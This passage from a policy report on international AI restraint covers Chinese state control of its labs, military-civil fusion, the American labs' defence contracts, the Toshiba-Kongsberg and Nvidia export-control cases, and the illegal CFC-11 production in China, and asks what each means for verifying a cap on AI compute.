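The leadership's priorities also count against a long pause. Framework 3.0 gives safety and development equal weight but calls innovation the first priority. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that AI safety had become a possible policy concern in China, but one secondary to economic growth. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Zhang argues in *The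 Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the country's AI rules look strict but are lenient in practice because the government wants the industry to grow.

Competition with the United States strengthens that preference. When the heads of American labs called for slower development in September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports, the state newspaper China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. This is evidence about what Beijing wants, though, and Beijing's position could change if American labs were visibly under the same limits. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but had not made up their minds about it.

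Censorship is the strongest evidence that Beijing can control companies for long periods, not only in short campaigns. For more than two decades, Chinese internet companies have paid moderators, blocked profitable content and adapted each new product to rules that cost them money. The party has enforced these rules through booms and slowdowns because it regards uncontrolled political speech as a threat to its rule. It could probably maintain a limit on AI for years if it came to see powerful models as a similar threat. It would be much less likely to do so if it saw the limit mainly as a concession to Washington.

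Another government would also have trouble checking whether the limit was still in force. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later removed the list from its website and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

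## Military-civil fusion and defence work by private AI firms

Beijing's power over its companies would be less reassuring to another government if a lab's work could continue inside the armed forces. Foreign officials often raise this worry about China because of military-civil fusion, its policy of combining civilian and military technology development. The leading American labs also work for the US armed forces, so Beijing has grounds for a similar worry.

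### The policy and the bodies that run it

Chinese leaders have tried to link the defence and civilian sectors since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from the Georgetown research centre CSET. Under Xi Jinping, the aim has been to let the People's Liberation Army draw on civilian technology and to make state arms companies compete with outsiders. Xi announced in March 2015 that fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press (2019).

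In 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission for military-civil fusion with Xi as its first director, and every province then set up its own. American officials began citing the policy as a reason for visa bans and investment limits, and the term faded from public documents. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, finds no mention of the term in the five-year plans of 2021 and 2026, and no public use of it by Xi since 2019.

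The article argues that Beijing hid the policy rather than dropping it. The party charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, and Shandong's commission was still operating in 2025. A naval research laboratory in Qingdao removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued the same kind of work. The article also infers that an unpublished national plan exists, but on thinner evidence, since it relies on an appendix to a Guangdong document that mentions a provincial plan. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear why use of the term declined, though they see the same goals behind it.

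### What the documents order and what companies do

China's military-civil fusion plans mostly tell officials to open military procurement to private companies and to encourage those companies to take part. The plans do not order every AI lab to hand over its models, although Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in 2020 that Chinese companies must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Some Chinese statutes do impose duties of this sort. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property.

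The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar criticism in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). In a summary of the report, CNAS (2021) called American concerns legitimate because Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But it also found that American officials had applied the idea of fusion too broadly. The first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it was an active participant in fusion, but could produce little evidence that the app had harmed national security.

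Much of the participation looks commercial. Chinese authorities use subsidies and tax incentives to persuade civilian companies to adapt their products for the military, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A company that wins one public contract can gain access to invitation-only work with higher profit margins. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations among the listed bidders for AI-related military contracts in two years, which suggests that companies do not take part only under orders.

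### Who supplies the PLA with AI

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for keywords and had a language model classify the notices. Where the two methods disagreed, a person decided. They defined AI broadly, including drones, simulators and data processing as well as language models, but left out medical systems. They then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

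| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate from the study's totals and averages. Companies that report no state ownership won nearly half of these contracts and 26% of their disclosed value, while state-owned enterprises won about 63% of the value. The largest state supplier, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts. The largest in the private group, iFlytek Digital, won 20. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were reportedly behind its new owners. None of the private suppliers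 the study profiles is a main frontier lab.

Several features of the data limit what it can show about AI labs:

- It contains no classified contracts, and some notices from early 2023 are missing.
- About a quarter of the notices give no value.
- McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about their own ownership, and they expect that many of those reporting none have informal ties to the state.
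- The period ends in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese language models much more popular.

The study also cannot show that fusion policy caused private companies to win this work. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously over the same years and would probably have attracted military buyers anyway. The PLA still reserved most major weapons contracts for state companies. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a combat drone, is one of the first known exceptions, but a former state aircraft designer founded it and provincial governments invested in it.

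Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional commission that seamless integration was unlikely. She still considered fusion an important part of Beijing's strategy, especially in new fields such as AI. The contract data fits that view reasonably well. Private companies have a real share of the work, but the PLA has not taken over the civilian AI industry.

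More recent evidence links the frontier labs more closely to the military. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a report by two US House committees, which found procurement records for servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen in a military command system. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit also visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The report does not establish what they discussed, and the committees' chairmen are campaigning for wider restrictions on Chinese models.

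The PLA can use many Chinese models without the developer's help, because anyone can download them. It often pays another company to install them. Its use of DeepSeek's models is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA. Repeated visits to Zhipu's offices are more suggestive, since the visitors presumably wanted something they could not download.

### What fusion adds to a Chinese promise

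Military-civil fusion could help Beijing enforce a cap on the compute used to train AI. Military buyers know the companies they deal with, and the state could award contracts and security clearances only to companies that observe the cap. This would add to the leverage the party already has through regulators and its own committees.

That extra leverage is probably small over the largest AI companies, where it would matter most. The private companies in the CSET sample won an average of about $415,000 each in disclosed contracts over two years. More than 200 of the 243 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest, so the work may matter a great deal to them. Losing a contract of that size would barely affect Alibaba or ByteDance.

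Fusion also gives the PLA a reason to oppose restraint. If it expects civilian labs to supply better planning software and cyber tools, it stands to lose when those labs pause. In Putnam's terms, a powerful group at the domestic table then has a stake in defeating the agreement or obtaining an exemption from it.

An exemption for defence work would make a government's promise about private AI companies hard to believe. If China promised that no company would train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, a lab could lend its engineers to a military research institute, which could train a larger model in a data centre reserved for defence without any company breaking the cap. The lab could also train the model itself under a secret contract, and officials could say that the agreement never covered defence.

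Some model development already takes place in Chinese military institutions. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. This kind of training can take far less compute than building a frontier model, so the finding does not show that the PLA could take over a lab's largest project.

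A shortage of chips makes such a transfer harder. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in 2026 that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that China still had much less computing power than the United States, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. A frontier training run for the PLA would therefore probably need chips that civilian companies now use. Foreign observers might notice if a large civilian data centre stopped serving customers, but if it kept running, they would have trouble telling whose model it was training.

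Public records would not settle whether a company has military customers. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed by Nvidia as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations under American sanctions for military ties. The buyers included a PLA unit, and the names of some others were concealed in official records. Even a company that wanted to prove it had no military customers might not know who ultimately used its products.

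In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which grew from 134 names to 188, according to Daily Sabah's *Soldiers without uniforms*. American officials who regard Alibaba as part of China's military system are unlikely to accept a promise that covers only its civilian work.

### The American labs' defence contracts

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's agreement, according to its notice, covered prototypes for both warfighting and office work. OpenAI had already agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a national laboratory that designs nuclear weapons.

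The four agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, more than the $535.5 million in disclosed contract values in CSET's entire Chinese dataset. The comparison is rough because the ceiling is a maximum, not actual spending, and the dataset covers only a small part of Chinese military purchasing. Still, it shows why a Chinese official might consider the American labs at least as close to the US military as DeepSeek or Moonshot is to the PLA.

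The Pentagon and private AI firms worked more closely together in 2026, except for Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded from defence work. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon to put its models on classified networks, and said it kept limits similar to those Anthropic had insisted on.

These arrangements ought to worry Beijing for the same reason that military-civil fusion worries Washington. If the United States promised that its companies would not train models above a certain size, the Pentagon or a national laboratory could still commission a larger one and classify the project. China could detect the data centre by satellite but could not tell who had ordered the work.

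Daily Sabah's commentary argues that the Chinese state mandates military use of civilian AI while the United States relies on contracts and legal mechanisms, with largely similar results. This is plausible as far as military access is concerned, since both countries' armed forces get advanced models. But the difference in how they get them could still matter when a government promises restraint.

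The two countries may differ in openness, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. The Pentagon announces most large contracts, and Congress can question officials about them, but the PLA also publishes thousands of award notices, which made CSET's study possible. Both governments keep their most sensitive work secret. Secrets can come out in more ways in the United States, including through court cases, a free press and employees who can resign and speak to journalists, though employees can go to prison for disclosing classified work. The Anthropic dispute revealed contract terms that a Chinese lab and the PLA would probably have kept private.

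The two systems differ more clearly in companies' power to refuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and kept its commercial business. A Chinese lab can decide not to bid for a military contract, but publicly rejecting a request that the party leadership considered important would be much riskier.

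This should reassure Beijing only a little, because the US government needs just one willing lab. Other contractors took over the work on Maven, and OpenAI moved onto classified networks as Anthropic was being forced out. American companies also do not always participate voluntarily. When officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, they claimed a power much like the one Pompeo had attributed to China.

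A secret military programme could defeat a pause or a compute cap, but not a promise to test models before public release, since a classified model would not reach the public. A pause could prevent such programmes only if both governments included their armed forces and let the other side check defence data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention does both, since it binds armies as well as factories and its challenge inspections extend to military sites.

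## How companies have weakened their governments' technology restrictions

Democratic governments have long tried to stop their companies from selling sensitive technology to rival powers, and companies have weakened these restrictions in four ways. Some break the rules and hide the sales, as the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba Machine did with sales to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Others design products that fall just under the limit, sell to permitted customers who pass the goods on to forbidden ones, with or without the company's knowledge, or persuade their governments to relax the rules. All three of these have happened with the American chip designer Nvidia's products since 2022, though nobody has shown that Nvidia took part in illegal resale.

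### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet propellers

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell the Soviet Union anything on CoCom's secret lists. But no treaty bound the members, CoCom could not punish anyone, and each government had to police its own exporters.

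A CoCom rule barred members from selling milling machines with more than two independently controlled axes of movement to the Soviet bloc. These machines can cut metal into the complex curves of a large propeller. The Soviet navy wanted them because a spy ring led by John Walker had told Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba Machine agreed in 1981 to supply four nine-axis machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the software and the numerical controllers (the computers that guide the cutting). Deliveries began in 1982. Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million under a 1983 deal, according to King's College London's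 *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

Both companies lied to get their export licences. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model to a civilian electricity works in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for less capable machines. Japanese inspectors did not notice that the exported machine was different from the one on the permit. Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report that a ministry official had written a memo telling Toshiba Machine how to get round the rules.

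Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said a Wako Koeki employee wrote to CoCom after colleagues refused to pay for his silence in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had deduced the sales from clues. The public learned of the sales from a Detroit newspaper on 27 April 1987. An inquiry commissioned by Toshiba later described stifled whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

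#### How much the machines helped

According to a secret American assessment, the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. A Pentagon source in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* said the estimated cost of responding was $25 billion to $30 billion. The timing makes this hard to accept fully. Japanese critics pointed out that Soviet submarines had become quieter from about 1980, before the first machine arrived. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, noted that the newest attack submarines were in the water by mid-1984, but the machines were not fully ready until that autumn. He still expected the machines to help the Soviets make good propellers faster and more cheaply.

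It is also unclear where all the machines went. An interpreter who accompanied the Toshiba Machine technicians said that two of the first four went to a Leningrad yard that built only surface ships. He believed the other two went to a nearby submarine yard. Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* links the quieter Soviet submarines of the 1980s partly to a roughly tenfold improvement in the accuracy of their gears, shafts and propellers. The imported machines could have contributed to that improvement, but nobody has established how much.

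#### The penalties

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty that King's College London values at more than $100 million. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company just 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. It convicted them only of supplying parts and software after the sale, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, extended the time limit and doubled its number of export investigators.

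Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving officials false information. It also proposed to extend its own time limit from two years to ten. Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Kongsberg's state ownership had not prevented any of this, and according to King's College London, its links to the state even made investigators reluctant to look further.

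Members of the U.S. Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group for at least two years. The parent company's chairman and president resigned within hours, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), though the chairman said the vote was not the reason.

Toshiba's American customers then lobbied to weaken the ban. Companies such as Tektronix, which could not get enough memory chips without Toshiba, argued that the ban would hurt American workers. Toshiba spent $3 million on its own campaign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*, the compromise in Congress would cost the group about $200 million a year in sales, compared with $2.5 billion under the Senate's version. The final sanctions, in the National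 Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988), stopped federal agencies from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg and the two subsidiaries for three years, but banned imports only from the subsidiaries.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered only chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule banned its sale to China.

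Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing power unchanged. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 to 400. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its connection speed was low enough to make it legal to sell. Slow connections slow down training when thousands of chips work on one model, though engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

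In October 2023 the US government stopped using connection speed as a test and restricted chips by their processing score, with an additional test for small chips with a lot of computing power for their size. A month later Nvidia said it was already developing new products for China that would comply, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia warns of sales hit in China from US chip curbs*. Nvidia had a strong reason to do so, since China and other restricted destinations had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue.

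One of the new products, the H20, scored about 2,370, or 15% of the H100's score, but had very fast memory, which is useful for running a finished model. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too. The restriction cost Nvidia about $7 billion in charges and lost sales in a single quarter, according to Duffy (2025), in *Nvidia says it's missing out on China sales as it awaits guidelines*.

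Nvidia openly built products up to a published limit, and officials took 12 months to close the first gap and another 18 to close the next. A cap on training compute would create a similar temptation. A lab limited to 10²⁶ FLOP could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and use its remaining computing power in ways the cap did not count, such as letting the finished model work longer on each answer.

### Resale and smuggling

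Smugglers have also taken banned chips into China through intermediaries. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked from press reports and other public evidence, which helps explain the wide range.

Other evidence indicates the demand but does not provide a count. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, including procurement notices and construction contracts, and found over $3 billion of plans and facilities that depended on restricted Nvidia processors, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. That sum includes buildings and power supplies. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns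 in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. They cannot show whether someone smuggled the chips into China or the developers rented them abroad.

American prosecutors have won some convictions. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, the smugglers used false shipping papers, much as Toshiba Machine had. On the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

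A larger, unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department has investigated whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them to China, and Malaysian authorities are checking what happened to chips imported by its Malaysian subsidiary. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate, and the allegations remain unproven.

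According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and two others had wanted for months to add Megaspeed to a trade blacklist, and accused the Commerce Department of obstructing this. If Bessent is right, the government was slow to act on a breach it already suspected.

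### Jensen Huang's lobbying

Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied to change the restrictions themselves and helped reverse the ban on selling H20 chips to China in the summer of 2025. In August the White House announced that Nvidia would receive export licences in return for 15% of its revenue from those sales. Weeks later Nvidia still had not resumed them, because the government had not written regulations for the arrangement.

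Huang won a larger concession in December, when Trump agreed to H200 sales to China. The H200's processing score is about the same as the H100's, more than three times the 2022 threshold and over six times the H20's. Nvidia could not have brought a chip that powerful under the limit by adjusting its design. The government would collect a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, so it would earn money from the trade it was restricting.

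The formal rule came in January 2026. It capped licensed chip shipments to China at half the quantity Nvidia sold to American customers and required independent US laboratories to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Far fewer chips reached China than Washington would have allowed, because Beijing discouraged the purchases. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, for the quarter ending on 25 October. Divided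 among the chips in Hong Kong, that would be $4,000 each, far below the market price, so most of them cannot have been part of the quarter's sales.

#### The resignation and what followed

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after The New York Times reported that he had had two extramarital relationships. One was with a former Megaspeed executive who, according to American intelligence officials, was passing information to Beijing. China denies this. On the day Huang resigned, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not established that she was a spy. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* notes that the relationship does not show that Huang disclosed secrets or broke export rules.

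American policy became stricter within days. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and was forming a board committee on national security and export controls (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt. Nvidia probably gave up less than it appeared to, since Beijing was already keeping most of the chips out.

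American chip policy is still uncertain. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump, at his meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, appeared to distinguish between the most advanced chips and older ones that American companies could continue to sell. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have signalled that they will push for stricter controls. These changes give foreign governments reason to think that the policy depends heavily on who has access to the president.

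### The companies' case and the reply

Huang argued that the restrictions would strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors, because Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei would spend the money on better chips. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and that some American officials came to believe selling the H200 could slow them down.

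Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Beijing kept most H200s out even after the United States approved their sale. Chinese labs are also short of computing power, so an imported chip helps them immediately, while Huawei would need years to turn extra revenue into a better product. The lost sales also did not obviously hurt Nvidia's ability to compete. Its revenue in the quarter ending in July 2025 was 56% higher than a year earlier, although it sold no H20s to customers in China.

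If Chinese chipmakers lack customers, the controls help them by removing their strongest competitor. But if they lack advanced manufacturing equipment, which the United States also restricts, extra customers will not help much until they can make more chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it has some confidence in domestic supply, but it could also be accepting slower AI progress now in return for independence later.

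### From export bans to limits at home

A limit on a country's own AI development would have different supporters than a ban on sales to a rival. The Soviet Union wanted Toshiba Machine to break CoCom's rules and helped it do so, but under an AI agreement, China would want American labs to comply and would look for signs of cheating. The US government would have less reason to look for violations than it does under an export ban. Breaking an export ban harms the security of the government that made the rule, while exceeding an agreed compute cap would mostly harm the other country and might even benefit the lab's own government.

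Outside pressure is therefore important. Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement after the scandal, while the US Congress was threatening to punish two of their best-known companies. Norway published its police findings partly to head off that punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. A country that relied on another's promise about AI would need comparable leverage, such as control over minerals or chips that the other side needs.

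The first Toshiba machines left Japan in 1982, but the Japanese government did not impose penalties until 1987. A similar enforcement delay would be a more serious problem for AI. A lab can complete a large training run in a few months, so inspectors who took even a year to discover a forbidden run would probably find a finished model.

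## Illegal CFC-11 production and the limits of enforcement from Beijing

Toshiba Machine deceived a democratic government for years, and Chinese factories have similarly deceived Beijing. CFC-11, a gas used to blow bubbles into insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. China promised under the Montreal Protocol to end production by 2010, but by 2013 illegal plants were making enough of it to affect air samples taken in Hawaii. The central government did not start a national campaign against them until August 2018, three months after foreign scientists published the evidence.

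### How scientists traced the gas

If nobody makes CFC-11, its concentration in the air should fall steadily, because the gas leaks only slowly out of old foam and eventually breaks down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured the decline at remote stations around the world. The concentration fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by half, which suggested a northern source. After 2012, autumn air in Hawaii that contained extra CFC-11 also began to contain extra amounts of other industrial gases, and the researchers used wind models to trace that air to eastern Asia.

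From these measurements, Montzka and colleagues calculated that global CFC-11 emissions were about 25% higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. They warned that unusual air circulation might account for up to half of the increase. But old foam and equipment could not plausibly explain the rest, since they would have had to leak at twice their earlier rate. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

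In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two island stations close enough to China to catch plumes of polluted air, and ran wind models to work out where each plume had come from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. UC San Diego, where some of the scientists worked, named the provinces of Shandong and Hebei as the main sources. Nobody has located the source of the remaining global rise, partly because few stations monitor Africa, South America and other parts of Asia.

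### Why foam makers went back to a banned gas

According to one explanation relayed by Yang (2024) in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, Beijing's own environmental policies helped create the demand for CFC-11. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings, so builders needed more insulation. In 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the main legal foaming agent, which harms ozone less than CFC-11 does. This made it more expensive to produce insulation legally.

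Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in London and Washington, contacted 21 of the companies, and 18 confirmed using CFC-11, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that the practice was common across the industry. EIA also thought up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies could have switched to the gas, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (2018).

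The 18 companies were not a random sample, so their answers cannot show how many others used the gas. EIA's estimate of Chinese emissions, 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year, is also higher than the central figure from the Korean and Japanese stations, though those stations covered only the east of the country. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reports that laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from some of the companies.

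One company said CFC-11 was about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne cheaper than HCFC-141b, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. Fines ranged from 5,000 yuan to 1 million yuan. At that price difference, a foam maker that used five tonnes of CFC-11 would save enough to cover the minimum fine. One plant that Shandong officials closed in 2012 had made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in 11 months.

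### What local officials knew

The illegal plants were small and hard to find. Some were unregistered and unnamed, and moved when inspectors came near. Their customers bought CFC-11 already mixed into a liquid ingredient for foam, so inspectors had to test the liquid to detect it. Yang explains that regulators closely supervised about 50 legal producers of ozone-depleting chemicals but lacked the resources to watch thousands of foam makers as closely. Regulators also had no equipment or procedures for finding CFC-11, because they did not expect anyone to use it again.

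Local governments had reasons not to search hard for illegal CFC-11. Chinese city and county leaders are promoted by the level of government above them, which has long rewarded growth and employment. Local budgets depend partly on taxes from local companies, and for decades local environment offices got their staff and money from those same local governments. In Xingfu, a Shandong town with about 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment, a strict inspection could have raised costs across the town's main industry.

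A manager at a legitimate chemical company said that local governments "turn a blind eye", according to The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*. One foam company told EIA that local officials phoned before municipal inspections to tell it to shut for the day.

Officials in Shandong closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar gas between 2013 and 2015, and courts convicted two people. In 2016 a Shandong environment office described "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11, and a year later another official wrote that foam makers were still using large amounts of it. Parts of the Chinese state had documented the problem before foreign scientists published anything about it. It is unclear whether these warnings reached the ministry responsible for China's obligations under the treaty.

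### The crackdown

At a treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018, Chinese delegates denounced EIA's report as baseless but said the authorities were already investigating the companies it named. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London later gave the results for 19 companies. Investigators had found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and were still examining six. They had also found two illegal producers, in Henan and Liaoning provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

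From August to October 2018, the environment ministry ran a nationwide campaign. Local governments inspected companies in their own areas, and the ministry then organised cross-checks to verify their reports, according to Yoshimoto (2018). Inspectors checked 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November, China told the other treaty members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

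In a second campaign in the summer of 2019, inspectors carried portable detectors. The ministry set up a hotline, paid for tips, and began monitoring carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. It also clarified that making a gas the country had already phased out counted as production without a permit. In 2024 the government raised the penalties substantially. But official statements were not always frank. In May 2019 a ministry centre said that significant use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible". *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reported this statement in the same week that Rigby and colleagues published their findings.

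Two papers published in February 2021 showed that emissions had fallen. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. By 2019, before the pandemic closed any factories, emissions were back to about their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the fall since 2014–2017. In the other paper, measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations put eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the rise.

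### Did central control fail or work?

Illegal producers supplied an industry across at least ten provinces for about five years, and inspectors never found most of their output. Montzka and colleagues estimate that factories worldwide secretly made between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The 2018 campaign uncovered 29.9 tonnes, about 0.1% of the lowest estimate for a single year. China Daily reported that the authorities seized and destroyed 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018. Most of the producers apparently stopped without being caught, so they kept their profits.

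The illegal production did stop, however. Foreign scientists measured the fall in emissions, so the evidence does not depend on Chinese statistics. The fall came within about 18 months of the first paper, in an industry of thousands of small companies. The campaign may have worked mainly by frightening people, which would explain why so little gas was found. An industry association also urged its members to boycott illegal foaming agents, according to EIA.

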